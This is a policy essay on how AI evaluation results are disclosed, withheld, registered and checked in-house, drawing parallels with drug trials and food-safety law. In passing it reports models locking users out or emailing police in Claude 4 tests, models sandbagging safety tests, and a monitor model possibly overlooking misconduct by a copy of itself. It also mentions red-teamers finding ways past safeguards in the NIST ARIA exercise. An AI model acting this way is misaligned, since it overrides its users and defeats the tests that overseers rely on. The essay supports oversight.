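Once an evaluator publishes its questions, later models may train on them and score well from memory. ISED thinks that withholding a few questions isn't enough, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar material for training. An evaluator can therefore justify keeping most of its questions and answers secret while it uses the test, but this doesn't justify hiding how many questions there were, what they covered or how the model scored.

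Bucknall and colleagues focus mainly on keeping test questions secret from the developer, which could record them when an evaluator sends them to a model on the developer's servers. A developer that cites leakage as a reason to hide its own test has a weaker case, since it is the party best placed to train on the questions. An impartial body can check for leakage by withholding part of a test and comparing the model's scores on the published and withheld parts. A much higher score on the published part suggests that the model was trained on it.

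### Cost and reputation

Writing for the public takes time, and Staufer and colleagues accept that thorough reporting may be hard for small evaluators. The effort involved can justify a short report, a few weeks' delay, or silence about routine checks that found nothing new. It is a poor reason to withhold an alarming result, because the staff have probably already described it to the managers who decide on the release. The STREAM team found that a few sentences could satisfy many of their criteria, and they provide a three-page template. An outsider who is told that publication would be too much work can ask whether an internal report exists.

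Disclosure can also hurt a company. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed in its Claude 4 system card that the model sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police in test scenarios involving serious wrongdoing. Much of the press coverage treated this as a fault specific to Claude, although other companies' models might have done the same in the same tests. Such coverage is unfair to the company that published the results, and it rewards other companies for withholding theirs.

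Embarrassment doesn't justify removing results. The developer can add context or publish a reply instead, and testing several companies' models would show whether the fault is peculiar to one of them. No company will cite its reputation as the reason for removing results, so outsiders have to look for a pattern in what it publishes and withholds. A developer that describes its successful defences in detail but withholds the failures "for security" is probably protecting its image.

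### The ARIA exercise

Political pressure may have suppressed a report on an AI security exercise, even though no AI company controlled the report. In October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation, ran the exercise at a security conference as part of a programme called ARIA. About 40 researchers spent two days looking for ways past the safeguards of several AI systems, including Meta's Llama model, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security product from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, they found 139 new ways past the safeguards. They also reportedly found some categories in NIST's own risk framework too vague to be useful.

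NIST never published the report, as a participant confirmed in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025). The participant noted that it was January 2025, the month Donald Trump took office, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. According to The Decoder's summary of WIRED's reporting, several people said NIST withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. A former NIST employee said it had already been "very difficult" to release such work under President Biden. One participant suspected hostility to anything connected with diversity programmes. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

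The political explanation is plausible but rests mostly on anonymous sources. The administration did not oppose this kind of testing in principle, since its July 2025 AI action plan called for it. It also did not stop all publication from the programme. In November 2025 NIST released *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, which reports on a pilot covering seven applications from five organisations. The abstract describes the pilot's procedure but does not mention the 139 findings. Another possible reason for withholding the results is that NIST disliked the criticism of its framework.

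NIST may have had security reasons to keep the exploits secret, but those reasons don't explain why it published nothing about the exercise. It could have released the number of findings, the systems affected, the kinds of harm and the criticism of its framework. Company representatives attended, so repairs could have begun in October. A change of government justifies at most a short delay while new officials read the report. If NIST had set a publication date before the exercise, everyone would have known that the report was late.

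### Forms of partial disclosure

Most of these reasons justify cutting or delaying only part of a report, and evaluators can release the rest in several ways. Delayed release suits unpatched flaws and results that would reveal an upcoming product, if the developer does not control the release date.

Bowen and colleagues propose that developers give government AI institutes a full version of their methods and results, which the institutes would then summarize for the developers' system cards. Some sharing of this kind already happens. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and internal policy guidance in 2025. An institute with this material can test a company's claims. But, as ARIA showed, a government can have its own reasons for withholding results. It may also protect companies in what it publishes. The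 UK institute once reported on the capabilities of four leading models without naming them, so readers couldn't tell which companies had made them.

*A public summary with a private annex* follows from ISED's advice to write for different audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies get more sensitive evidence, and the developer gets the details it needs to fix problems. The summary should mention the annex, describe its contents and list who has read it. Otherwise readers can't tell how much evidence and work the summary is based on.

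A statement about whether redactions affect a report's conclusions, such as SecureBio's, is most useful when it comes from someone who has read the full text and has no stake in the model, such as STREAM's independent body. A statement that the redactions do affect the conclusions is also useful, because it lets readers know not to rely on the published evidence alone.

The least informative form of disclosure that Bowen and colleagues accept is *threshold reporting*, in which the developer says only whether a model crossed a stated danger level. A company could abuse this by choosing the level after seeing the score. To get full marks under STREAM, the company has to disclose whether it set the level before or after the test.

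Apollo Research decides how widely to share each project by weighing the benefits against the risks, a practice it calls differential publishing. Every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to lower the level has to make the case for it. ISED, by contrast, defaults to maximising transparency. Apollo's rule is sensible at the beginning of a project, when nobody knows what the work will uncover, because publication can't be undone. The rule is riskier once the results are in, because staff may move on without ever making the case for publishing, while customers are already using the model. A compulsory review at the end of each project, with written reasons for continued secrecy, would largely solve this.

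### What a report should still contain

Four sets of recommendations describe what readers need even from a partly redacted report. ISED's recommendations cover evaluations of any kind. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in July 2026 for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. STREAM has 28 criteria for chemical and biological question sets. Audit Cards are a format for describing who carried out an evaluation and under what conditions.

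| Matter | ISED | International Network | STREAM | Audit Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards during the test | Part of the general description of the system | On or off, with the reason | Which were active, and any attempts to get past them | Whether evaluators had access with or without them |
| Statistical uncertainty | Confidence intervals in almost all cases | Required | Required, with the number of runs | Left to guidance on each kind of test |
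| Meaning of the result | Caveats and limits | Outside its scope | Which scores would indicate danger | Assumptions and limits |
| Conflicts of interest | Relationship with the developer | Not covered | Developer's part in making the test; graders' affiliations | How evaluators were chosen and paid |
| Sensitive material | Shared only with trusted bodies | Test questions may stay private | Omitted if an independent body vouches for it | Redacted; recipients left open |

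Some of these items change what a result means, even though they look technical. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. The International Network wants evaluators to adjust their prompts on one part of a test and report results only from another, because a score on the questions used for adjustment can mislead. It also tells them to keep complete logs and report any signs that the model recognised the test. However, much of this advice concerns what to record, and evaluators could follow that part without publishing their records.

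Two of STREAM's criteria deal with the decision to release the model. Developers should report how long they had to interpret the results before the launch, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant. These details would help readers spot a rushed or contested decision. But STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a badly designed test.

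Audit Cards instead cover the terms under which an evaluation was done. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 and found that most described what the evaluators tested and how. Only seven gave details of the evaluators' access, time or computing power, and only three covered matters such as how the evaluators were selected, their contracts or conflicts of interest. The scoring was coarse and the sample small, but omissions on this scale are hard to dismiss. The omitted facts are also the easiest to publish, because knowing how many days an evaluator had with a model would not help a terrorist. For a commissioned biology test, the best choice would be to use STREAM to report the test itself and an Audit Card to report the terms.

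### Results with and without safeguards

A test without safeguards estimates what a model could do for someone who got past its defences. A test with safeguards shows how well those defences work. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report both, because each combination of results calls for a different response:

| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
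|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Low risk, even if someone removes the safeguards | Perhaps safe now, but the developer needs better safeguards for its next model |
| Dangerous ability found | Perhaps safe to offer through the company's servers, but not for download | Not safe to release until the safeguards improve |

Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with chemistry questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o showed similar ability, answering 70–75% of questions correctly, but o1 complied with only 10–15% of the dangerous requests, compared with about half for GPT-4o. Someone who saw only the ability scores would have thought the two models equally risky. Bowen and colleagues used only 39 dangerous questions and do not present the figures as a safety assessment, but the gap is wide enough to support their point.

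Their survey of company reports in early 2025 found that OpenAI had compared both versions of o1 in detail. Anthropic reported only on versions that rarely refused, and Google only on models with safeguards. Meta stated in a single sentence that it had not detected "meaningful uplift" for malicious actors from Llama 3.1, and did not make clear which version it had tested. That omission matters because anyone can download Llama 3.1 and remove its safeguards.

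One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If a model can't help anyone make a weapon, it hardly matters whether it refuses such requests. Bowen and colleagues answer that the refusal rate still shows whether the safeguards will be good enough for a more capable successor. Likewise, a model that refuses reliably today may stop doing so under a new jailbreak, and governments need to know how bad that would be.

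The security objection is more serious, because a developer may have to train a version without safeguards, which would be very useful to a thief. Strict access controls reduce this risk, and publishing the score adds little risk if the developer already makes such a version for its own tests. The training can also weaken the model. STREAM notes that o1 did better *with* safeguards on two chemical and biological tests. The result without safeguards is therefore not always the worst case, which is another reason to publish results both with and without them.

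### The biology case in three disclosures

Suppose the developer in the biology case decides to publish something after all. All the figures below are invented. A detailed disclosure might read:

> We asked the model 200 questions about problems a novice would face in making a biological weapon. We decided beforehand that a score above 60% would indicate substantial help. With safeguards off, the model scored 71% (95% confidence interval 65% to 77%). Novices using the internet scored 34%. With safeguards on, the model refused 194 questions, but our testers got answers to 30 of them in 300 hours. We have removed the questions and the testers' prompts. A government institute has read the full report and says that these cuts do not affect the conclusions. The staff who ran the test own shares in the company.

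A reader can infer from the disclosure that the model passed the danger level by more than chance would explain, and that a persistent attacker could get some of the answers. An outside biologist could reasonably argue that the company should not have released the model. The disclosure does not show how many answers a longer attack would have produced, or whether a novice could make a weapon, since answering questions is easier than laboratory work.

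The company could publish a threshold statement instead:

> Without safeguards, the model crossed our threshold for giving substantial help to novices seeking biological weapons, but it did not cross it with safeguards in place. We have given the details to a government institute.

Readers still learn that the model has a dangerous ability and that only its safeguards keep the public from using it. That gives rival developers a reason to check their own models, and officials a reason to ask how well the company protects this one from theft. But readers can't tell where the threshold was, how far the model exceeded it or how hard anyone tried to break the safeguards. The company also doesn't claim that the institute it mentions agreed with its decision, though the mention sounds reassuring.

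The shortest version is a bare assurance:

> We evaluated the model for biological risks before release and concluded that it was safe to deploy with our standard safeguards.

A reader can infer from this that some test took place and that the company was satisfied. The same sentence would fit a model that had scored 5%. Fear of helping attackers explains the cuts in the detailed disclosure, and a very cautious company might cite that fear to defend the threshold statement. It doesn't explain the bare assurance, because admitting that a model crossed a threshold reveals no method. The company could reply that the admission would attract attackers, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all gave public warnings of this general kind in 2025.

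### Whether companies hoard safety research

Some critics suspect that AI companies withhold important safety findings to gain an advantage or avoid trouble, and there is some evidence for this. Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told them that the company had become wary of publishing work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that much of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Self-driving car companies seem to behave similarly. Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues found in *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) that they are reluctant to share crash data because they treat safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

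There are also plausible innocent explanations for withholding results. Researchers at AI companies are busy, and writing a paper takes weeks that they could spend on the next model. Many results are minor or inconclusive. Some safety research would also help rivals build more capable models, since a better way of supervising a model can make it more useful as well as safer. Companies sometimes publish embarrassing results, as Anthropic did with Claude 4.

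These explanations probably account for most of the unpublished work, because most research is unremarkable. They are much less convincing for an alarming result about a model the public can already use. Such a result is important enough to write up, and a threshold statement would take minutes and give rivals nothing. If staff lack time, reassuring and alarming results should go unpublished about equally often, whereas a company that hoards results will publish the reassuring ones and withhold the alarming ones. Outsiders can't make this comparison without a list of the evaluations the company ran. A company that blames its backlog could let an independent expert see the list and choose a few results for publication.

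## Selective publication and the registration of evaluations

A company can mislead readers with true results if it chooses which ones to publish after seeing them all. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the file-drawer problem in 1979. In his worst case, as *In the Literature* (2009) retells it, journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the 95% that found nothing stay in researchers' drawers. Every published article could be honest, but none of the reported effects would be real. Medicine's main remedy is registration, which means publicly recording that a study will take place, and how, before anyone knows the result.

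### Antidepressant trials

To win approval for a drug, a company must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not it publishes them, so the agency's files are close to a complete record. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by former FDA drug reviewer Erick Turner and colleagues, compared these files with what medical journals published about 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

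The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that, in Turner's opinion, suggested a positive outcome, and only 3 were published much as the FDA saw them. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive. The articles exaggerated the drugs' effect size by 32% overall, and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

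Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Effect size here means the average difference between drug and placebo, measured in standard deviations.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Positive, according to the FDA | 38 | 15 |
| Other trials that journals reported accurately | 3 of 36 (4 of 37 in the 2022 count) | 7 of 15 |
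| Effect size in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Inflation | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Trials of the newer drugs were still more likely to be published accurately if their results were positive. All 15 positive trials appeared accurately in journals, but six of the 15 others were never published, five of them trials of a single drug, vilazodone. Two more, both of desvenlafaxine, had failed on their planned measures and were published together in one article. Pooling the two trials and using a different method for patients who dropped out produced a statistically significant benefit. The article also reported the two separate failures, starting on the fifth page of the results.

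Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to attribute much of the improvement to registration rules and similar policies, though lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced it anyway. The sample is small, and the inflation for the newer drugs disappeared when they counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved, so the 0.05 figure is not firm.

Nobody holds comparable files on AI models. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. In 2008, Turner's team could not tell whether drug companies or journal editors were responsible for the missing trials. When a result is missing from a system card, the developer is responsible, because it publishes the card itself.

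### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about selective publication in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a popularity ranking of models. Users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores, which developers cite when they launch a model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the organisers had let a few developers enter many unreleased variants privately, see their scores, and publish only the ones they chose. Meta tested 27 variants in a single month before it released Llama 4.

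Publishing only the best of several scores biases a ranking because every score contains some luck. A developer that enters 27 equally good variants of a model and keeps the highest score will tend to keep the luckiest. Singh and colleagues therefore recommended that every score become permanently public once a developer submits a model, and that no developer test more than about three variants at a time. They disclosed that many of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

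The organisers, then called LMArena, replied that they published a score only for the model that the developer released. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that this missed the main point, since a developer could still pick the best-scoring model and leave the other scores unpublished. A technical note that appears to come from the organisers, *Feedback on Figure 7*, disputed the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* includes a simulation in which testing 20 variants adds about 100 points. According to the note, that gain came entirely from how much random variation the simulation assumed. In the organisers' own simulation of 50 identical variants, the differences were negligible. They also argued that new votes after the release soon remove any advantage from a lucky start.

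They have a good case about luck, whose effect shrinks as votes accumulate. But developers have little reason to submit 27 identical models. The highest scorer among 27 different ones may simply be the one that best suits the tastes of Arena's voters, and more votes from the same people won't correct that. Meta's highly ranked entry was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that people could not download.

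LMArena has since promised, in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, to state openly that every developer may test several variants. If a developer tests more than ten in parallel, LMArena will label its score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in after the release. Under LMArena's policy, updated in September 2025, only generally available models appear on the leaderboard, and a public log records changes of method. None of these measures discloses how the discarded variants scored.

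### What a reassuring result is worth

In a test for dangerous ability, a developer benefits when its model fails, whereas a drug company needs its drug to succeed and a developer on Chatbot Arena needs its model to win votes. Failure is much easier to produce than success, because weak elicitation is enough. The model may also contribute to the failure. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) notes that the latest International AI Safety Report cites evidence of models "sandbagging", or underperforming in safety tests. A developer that runs several tests of a dangerous model can therefore expect at least one reassuring result without cheating.

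In an invented example, a reader thinks before any test that a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. The test gives a reassuring result with probability 0.4 if the model is dangerous and 0.9 if it is safe. The reader can then imagine 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 safe models going through the same procedure and count how many of each would produce what the reader sees.

| What the reader knows | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that the model is dangerous |
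|---|---|---|---|
| The developer ran one test, would have published any result, and reports that it was reassuring | 400 | 900 | 31% |
| The developer ran three independent tests and published one reassuring result | 784 | 999 | 44% |
| The developer registered one test, withholds only alarming results, and has published nothing | 600 | 100 | 86% |

In the first case, 400 of the 1,300 models with a reassuring result (31%) are dangerous, so the test gives the reader useful information.

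In the second case, a dangerous model produces no reassuring result only if all three tests are alarming, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. So the developer has a reassuring result to publish for 784 of the 1,000 dangerous models and 999 of the 1,000 safe ones. A reader who knows this can lower the probability that the model is dangerous only from 50% to 44%. A reader who doesn't know about the other two tests will see the same true result and wrongly lower it to 31%. After ten tests, almost every model would have at least one reassuring result, so the reader would learn almost nothing from seeing one published.

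In the third case, the reader learns the most despite seeing no result. An alarming result would have come from 600 dangerous models and 100 safe ones, so the missing result raises the chance that the model is dangerous to 86%. Publishing the alarming result would have led to the same 86%, so the developer gains nothing by withholding it from a reader who reasons this way. If the developer had registered all three tests and published only one reassuring result, the two missing results would raise the chance to 94%.

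The third case assumes that the developer has no other reason for silence. If it also fails to publish 30% of all its results because its staff are busy, silence raises the chance of danger only to about 66%. A register therefore needs deadlines and a stated reason for every missing result. Without a register, silence is even weaker evidence, because the developer may never have run the test. A reader who thought the developer was equally likely to have run it or not could raise the chance of danger only to about 59%.

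Readers may not infer that an unpublished result is bad. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) ran experiments in which one player could reveal a number to another or hide it. Players tended to hide bad numbers, and the other players weren't suspicious enough when they were told nothing. A register should therefore mark overdue results conspicuously, so that readers don't have to notice what is missing.

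The calculation also assumes that the three tests are independent. Tests by one team with the same prompts will tend to miss the same things, so the developer gains less by choosing among them. But if weak elicitation raised the chance that a dangerous model passes from 0.4 to 0.8, even a single test with guaranteed publication would lower the reader's estimate only to 47%. Registration can't fix a weak test, but it can make the developer state beforehand how much effort it will put into elicitation, so that outsiders can object before the results are in.

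### Registration in medicine

The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of medical trials, in 2000, but sponsors made little use of it at first. By 2004, members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors had already refused studies that gave the sponsor control over publication. That year they announced that they would publish a trial only if it had been registered before the first patient enrolled. The rule took effect in 2005, and the number of registered trials rose by 73% within five months that year. According to Turner and colleagues, many journals that claim to follow the rule still publish trials registered late or not at all.

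A registry entry names the trial's main outcome, so readers can check whether the researchers later switched to a more flattering one. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large American trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to name their main outcome in a register. Other things also changed, including the quality of the ordinary care that new treatments were compared with, but they are unlikely to explain the whole fall from 57% to 8%.

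Unlike the journal editors' rule, a 2007 US law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, applies even to companies that don't want to publish. It covers most trials of drugs and medical devices after the earliest stage. The sponsor must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and must normally post summary results within a year of finishing the main data collection. The government can fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day.

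Compliance with trial reporting rules has been mediocre. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of them on time and for 64% overall, including late reports. Drug and device companies did considerably better than universities and hospitals. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general looked at 72 publicly funded trials whose results were due in 2019 and 2020, and found that about half were late or missing. Turner and colleagues blame the weak enforcement on a lack of political will, and cite an estimate that the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected.

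Registration was useful even when sponsors didn't report results, because without it DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre could not have counted the missing ones.

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethics for medical research, is broader than the American law. It requires researchers to register a study before the first participant joins and to make negative and inconclusive results public as well as positive ones. The association can't punish anyone who ignores it, though ethics committees and some national laws refer to it. The duty exists partly because participants accept risks to produce knowledge that others can use. Most AI evaluations have no human participants, since the evaluator puts questions to a model. OpenAI's 2024 experiment on biological threats had 100 participants, who might reasonably have expected their work to inform somebody besides OpenAI,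 but the Declaration covers only medical research.

### European food-safety studies

European food law is a closer parallel to in-house AI evaluation, because companies pay for most of the studies used to judge their products and often carry them out. Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 has applied since March 2021 to products that need a scientific opinion from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), such as pesticides, food additives and genetically modified crops. A company that commissions or carries out a study to support an application must notify EFSA without delay, giving the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the start and planned completion dates.

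When the company applies for approval, EFSA compares the application with the list of notified studies. If the company relies on a study it never notified, or leaves out one that it did notify, the application is invalid unless the company has a good justification. The company can supply what is missing and apply again, but EFSA then waits six months before it starts checking the new application's validity. This delay can cost a company with a product ready to sell more than a fine would, and EFSA can impose it without going to court.

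Outside laboratories in the EU must also notify EFSA of the studies that companies commission from them, so a company can hide a commissioned study only if the laboratory breaks the law too. In-house studies have no such cross-check, and EFSA may not find out about one that the company neither notifies nor uses. The duty also covers only studies meant to support an application, so a company could call an early experiment exploratory until it knows the result.

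EFSA publishes a notification only after it has received the corresponding application and decided what to disclose about the studies, so competitors don't learn about a product years before its launch. AI developers also worry about competitors learning of unreleased models early. The same arrangement would address this concern, but models that a company uses only internally would need their own publication date.

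### What a register of AI evaluations would record

The most detailed proposal is *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026), a protocol that divides an evaluation into six phases. Before collecting data, the evaluator settles the purpose, design and project plan and submits them to a repository that timestamps them. The evaluator then collects and analyses the data, draws conclusions, and adds a final report explaining every departure from the plan. The protocol allows such departures, as well as exploratory analysis, provided readers can tell which parts were planned.

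UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records agreement among government institutes that evaluators should state what they are evaluating for before they start. Other groups are still working out common practices. Evals-consensus is collecting the views of researchers, companies and officials over several rounds, and the working group described in NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) is developing ways to compare biological evaluations. The group distinguishes tests of an underlying model, a complete system, a set of safeguards, and how much AI helps people. A register entry should specify which of these the evaluator is testing, because readers can easily mistake a reassuring result about safeguards for one about ability.

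In the biology case, an entry might look like this. The details are invented.

| Item | Entry before the test |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model give novices substantial help with a biological weapon? |
| Model | An arbitrary identifier; tested with safeguards off, then on |
| Test | 200 questions; sealed copy deposited |
| Effort | Ten attempts at each question; 300 hours of attempts to get past the safeguards |
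| Danger level | More than 60% correct with safeguards off |
| Exclusions | Only runs lost to software faults, with their number |
| Earlier tests | Two pilots on a previous version |
| Evaluator | In-house team whose members own shares in the company |
| Result due | At release, or after six months if there is no release |

Afterwards the evaluator would add the result, any changes to the plan, and the reason for withholding anything. The items on effort and earlier tests matter more in AI than their equivalents in medicine because repeating a test with a different set-up is so easy. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) observes that machine learning researchers normally guard against over-tuning by keeping some test data separate, but an experiment on how an agent behaves often has nothing equivalent to set aside. Readers therefore need to know how many configurations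 the evaluator tried.

Evaluators can register an evaluation and still keep its questions secret. PREP-Eval allows private entries that only selected reviewers can see. An evaluator could also publish a hash of the question file, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone alters it. The evaluator could later prove to an auditor that the questions had not changed, without making them public. But a company could register ten private plans and disclose only the one with good results, so the registrar would also have to publish the number of plans for each model.

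A company could also run the test first and register it afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that an outside reviewer can discourage this by asking for small changes to the plan, because a company that had already run the test would have to run it again. A stronger safeguard is to register before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its plan on 25 March 2026, after trying 11 configurations on 14 existing models. The plan fixed the data, the configurations, the exclusion rules and the kinds of future model that would count, and was then applied to six models that came out later. A developer could do the same for its next release, since it usually knows which dangers it will have to test for.

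Advance registration would also help evaluators who get little time. PREP-Eval is poorly suited to very short projects, such as SecureBio's examination of Astra. But much of the planning can be done without the model, so an evaluator could register its plan weeks before it gets access.

Hardly anyone registers AI evaluations now. A funding appeal, Manifund's *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, reports that the *Evaluation Cards* team found its preregistration field empty for all 635 benchmarks it tracks. The appeal's author is raising money to build a registration format and so has a stake in this claim. An empty field in a public database also doesn't prove that a company made no plan internally. The *Evaluation Cards* website treats a developer's silence about a safety benchmark as informative, but without a register that silence is weak evidence.

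### Which tests to register

Developers have a reasonable objection to registering evaluations. They run thousands of automated tests while training a model, many of them on every intermediate version. If each test needed a registry entry, staff would spend their time on paperwork, and readers would struggle to find the few entries that matter. Carro and colleagues advise against using their protocol for routine tests with settled methods or for purely exploratory work.

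Developers should register only the evaluations on which a release decision depends. American law similarly exempts the earliest drug trials from registration. PREP-Eval also suggests that a developer specify in advance which tests will check progress during training and which will assess the finished model. Only the tests of the finished model would need public entries. Most developers could draw up the list from their safety frameworks. Each major release would probably require dozens of entries, which is manageable for companies of this size.

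Under the narrower rule, a developer could be tempted to run five unregistered pilots of its biology test, find a version that the model fails, and register that version. The public would see a registered plan and a result published on time, but would not know about the pilots. Two conditions borrowed from food law would make this harder. A developer could not cite an unregistered test as evidence that a model is safe, and it could not leave a registered test out of the system card. A third condition would cover the pilots. If any earlier test of the same danger gave an alarming result, the developer would have to report it with the registered one and explain why it relied on the later test. Whoever decides on the release should also have to confirm in writing that they saw no other alarming result on that danger, because any such result they saw was part of the decision, even if staff called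 the test a pilot.

Red-teaming is harder to register because testers looking for unknown weaknesses can't list beforehand what they will try. They can still register that the exercise will take place, who will do it, how many hours they will spend, and when they will report, as NIST could have done for the ARIA exercise.

A register also needs someone who can enforce it. EFSA can hold up a product, but in most places a developer needs no licence to release a model, and Carro and colleagues leave open who would run the repository. AI statutes could compel registration, as could large customers if they refused to rely on unregistered tests when choosing a model. Outside evaluators could start sooner by registering every commissioned evaluation on the day they sign the agreement, provided the agreement doesn't require them to keep the evaluation's existence secret.

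## When the company evaluates its own model

Most norms of research integrity assume two parties with different interests, but a company that tests its own model signs no agreement with an outside evaluator. Toxicologists and industrial inspectors have long had rules for in-house testing that separate people within one organisation. AI developers have adopted few of these rules, though in 2026 Anthropic let METR review two of its reports on its own model.

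### What is left of the ordinary norms

Disclosing the conflict of interest achieves little, because readers of an OpenAI system card already know that OpenAI employs the evaluators and sells the model. More specific facts would help them, such as whether an evaluator's bonus depends on the launch, whether she helped train the model, and who could change her report.

Recusal would exclude nearly everyone in a company that pays its staff partly in shares. A similar problem arises when developers use one AI model to grade another's answers, as they increasingly do. Business Standard notes Anthropic's warning that such graders may favour models from the same company. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a monitor, would overlook misconduct by a copy of itself. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), an older Claude model did most of the grading.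 This bias is easier to reduce than human bias because a developer can have a competitor's model grade the same answers.

An in-house evaluator has no contractual right to publish, and her employment contract usually requires confidentiality. American copyright law treats the employer as the author of what she writes as part of her job, so the company owns her report as well as her data. Medical editors tell authors to insist on access to their data, but she loses that access when she leaves the company.

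Scientific authors can also refuse to put their names to a paper they consider misleading, which may stop its publication. An evaluator who objects to a paragraph in a system card can ask the company to remove her name, if the card lists it, but the company will still publish the card.

Registration still works in-house, but someone at the company has to check that the staff followed the registered plan, and that person shouldn't report to the manager who wants to launch the model.

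### Good Laboratory Practice

Toxicology had the same problem in the 1970s, when makers of drugs and pesticides either tested their own products or paid a laboratory to do it. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, carried out perhaps a third of all toxicology tests in the United States. In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the FDA, became suspicious of an IBT study of the arthritis drug naproxen and asked to see the records. Investigators found that IBT had invented data and replaced animals that died during studies without recording it. The watering system in one animal room was so faulty that staff called the room the Swamp, and many rats that died there decomposed before anyone could examine them. Regulators later rejected most of the IBT studies they reviewed, and in 1983 a jury convicted three former IBT managers of fraud.

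IBT was an outside contractor, so the scandal is not evidence that in-house tests are worse. But at about the same time, FDA investigators found serious faults in studies that the drug company G.D. Searle had run itself. The records of one study listed a rat as alive, then dead, then alive again.

The FDA responded with Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), rules that took effect in 1979 for the animal and laboratory studies used to support applications to the agency. GLP explicitly allows the same company to be both sponsor and laboratory. To make the results trustworthy, it divides duties among different people and requires them to keep a record.

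One scientist, the study director, is responsible for the conduct of the study and signs the final report. A quality assurance unit, whose members may not work on that study, inspects the study while it is under way and compares the report with the raw data. The unit reports any problems to the study director and laboratory management, and signs a statement in the report listing its inspection dates. An archivist keeps the plan, the raw data and the report. Anyone who later corrects the report must add a signed amendment explaining the change.

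The quality assurance unit also keeps a master schedule of every study at the laboratory, and FDA inspectors may examine it. A study with an unwelcome result therefore stays on the schedule even if the company never publishes it. The inspectors don't normally ask for the unit's own findings, because its staff would probably write less candidly for a regulator. If a laboratory seriously breaks the rules, the FDA can refuse to accept its studies.

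GLP checks whether scientists followed their plan and recorded the results honestly, but not whether the plan could find a danger. John Peterson Myers, Frederick vom Saal and colleagues argued in 2009 that regulators had relied too heavily on GLP studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics. They said some of these studies had used a strain of rat that responds weakly to hormones. Scientists who had done such studies disagreed, but a laboratory could comply with GLP in every detail and still choose a strain unsuited to the test. Likewise, an AI company could keep perfect records of a test with weak elicitation.

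### In-house inspectors

GLP bars quality assurance staff from conducting the study but lets the people who designed a product also test it. ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for organisations that inspect things such as lifts, boilers and building work, is stricter. Under its 2012 edition, an in-house inspection body that works only for its parent company must be a separate and identifiable part of that company with its own reporting line, and its inspectors may not design, make or maintain the things they inspect. A looser category lets one company both make and inspect a product, provided no individual does both for the same item. In either case, inspectors' pay may not depend on the results.

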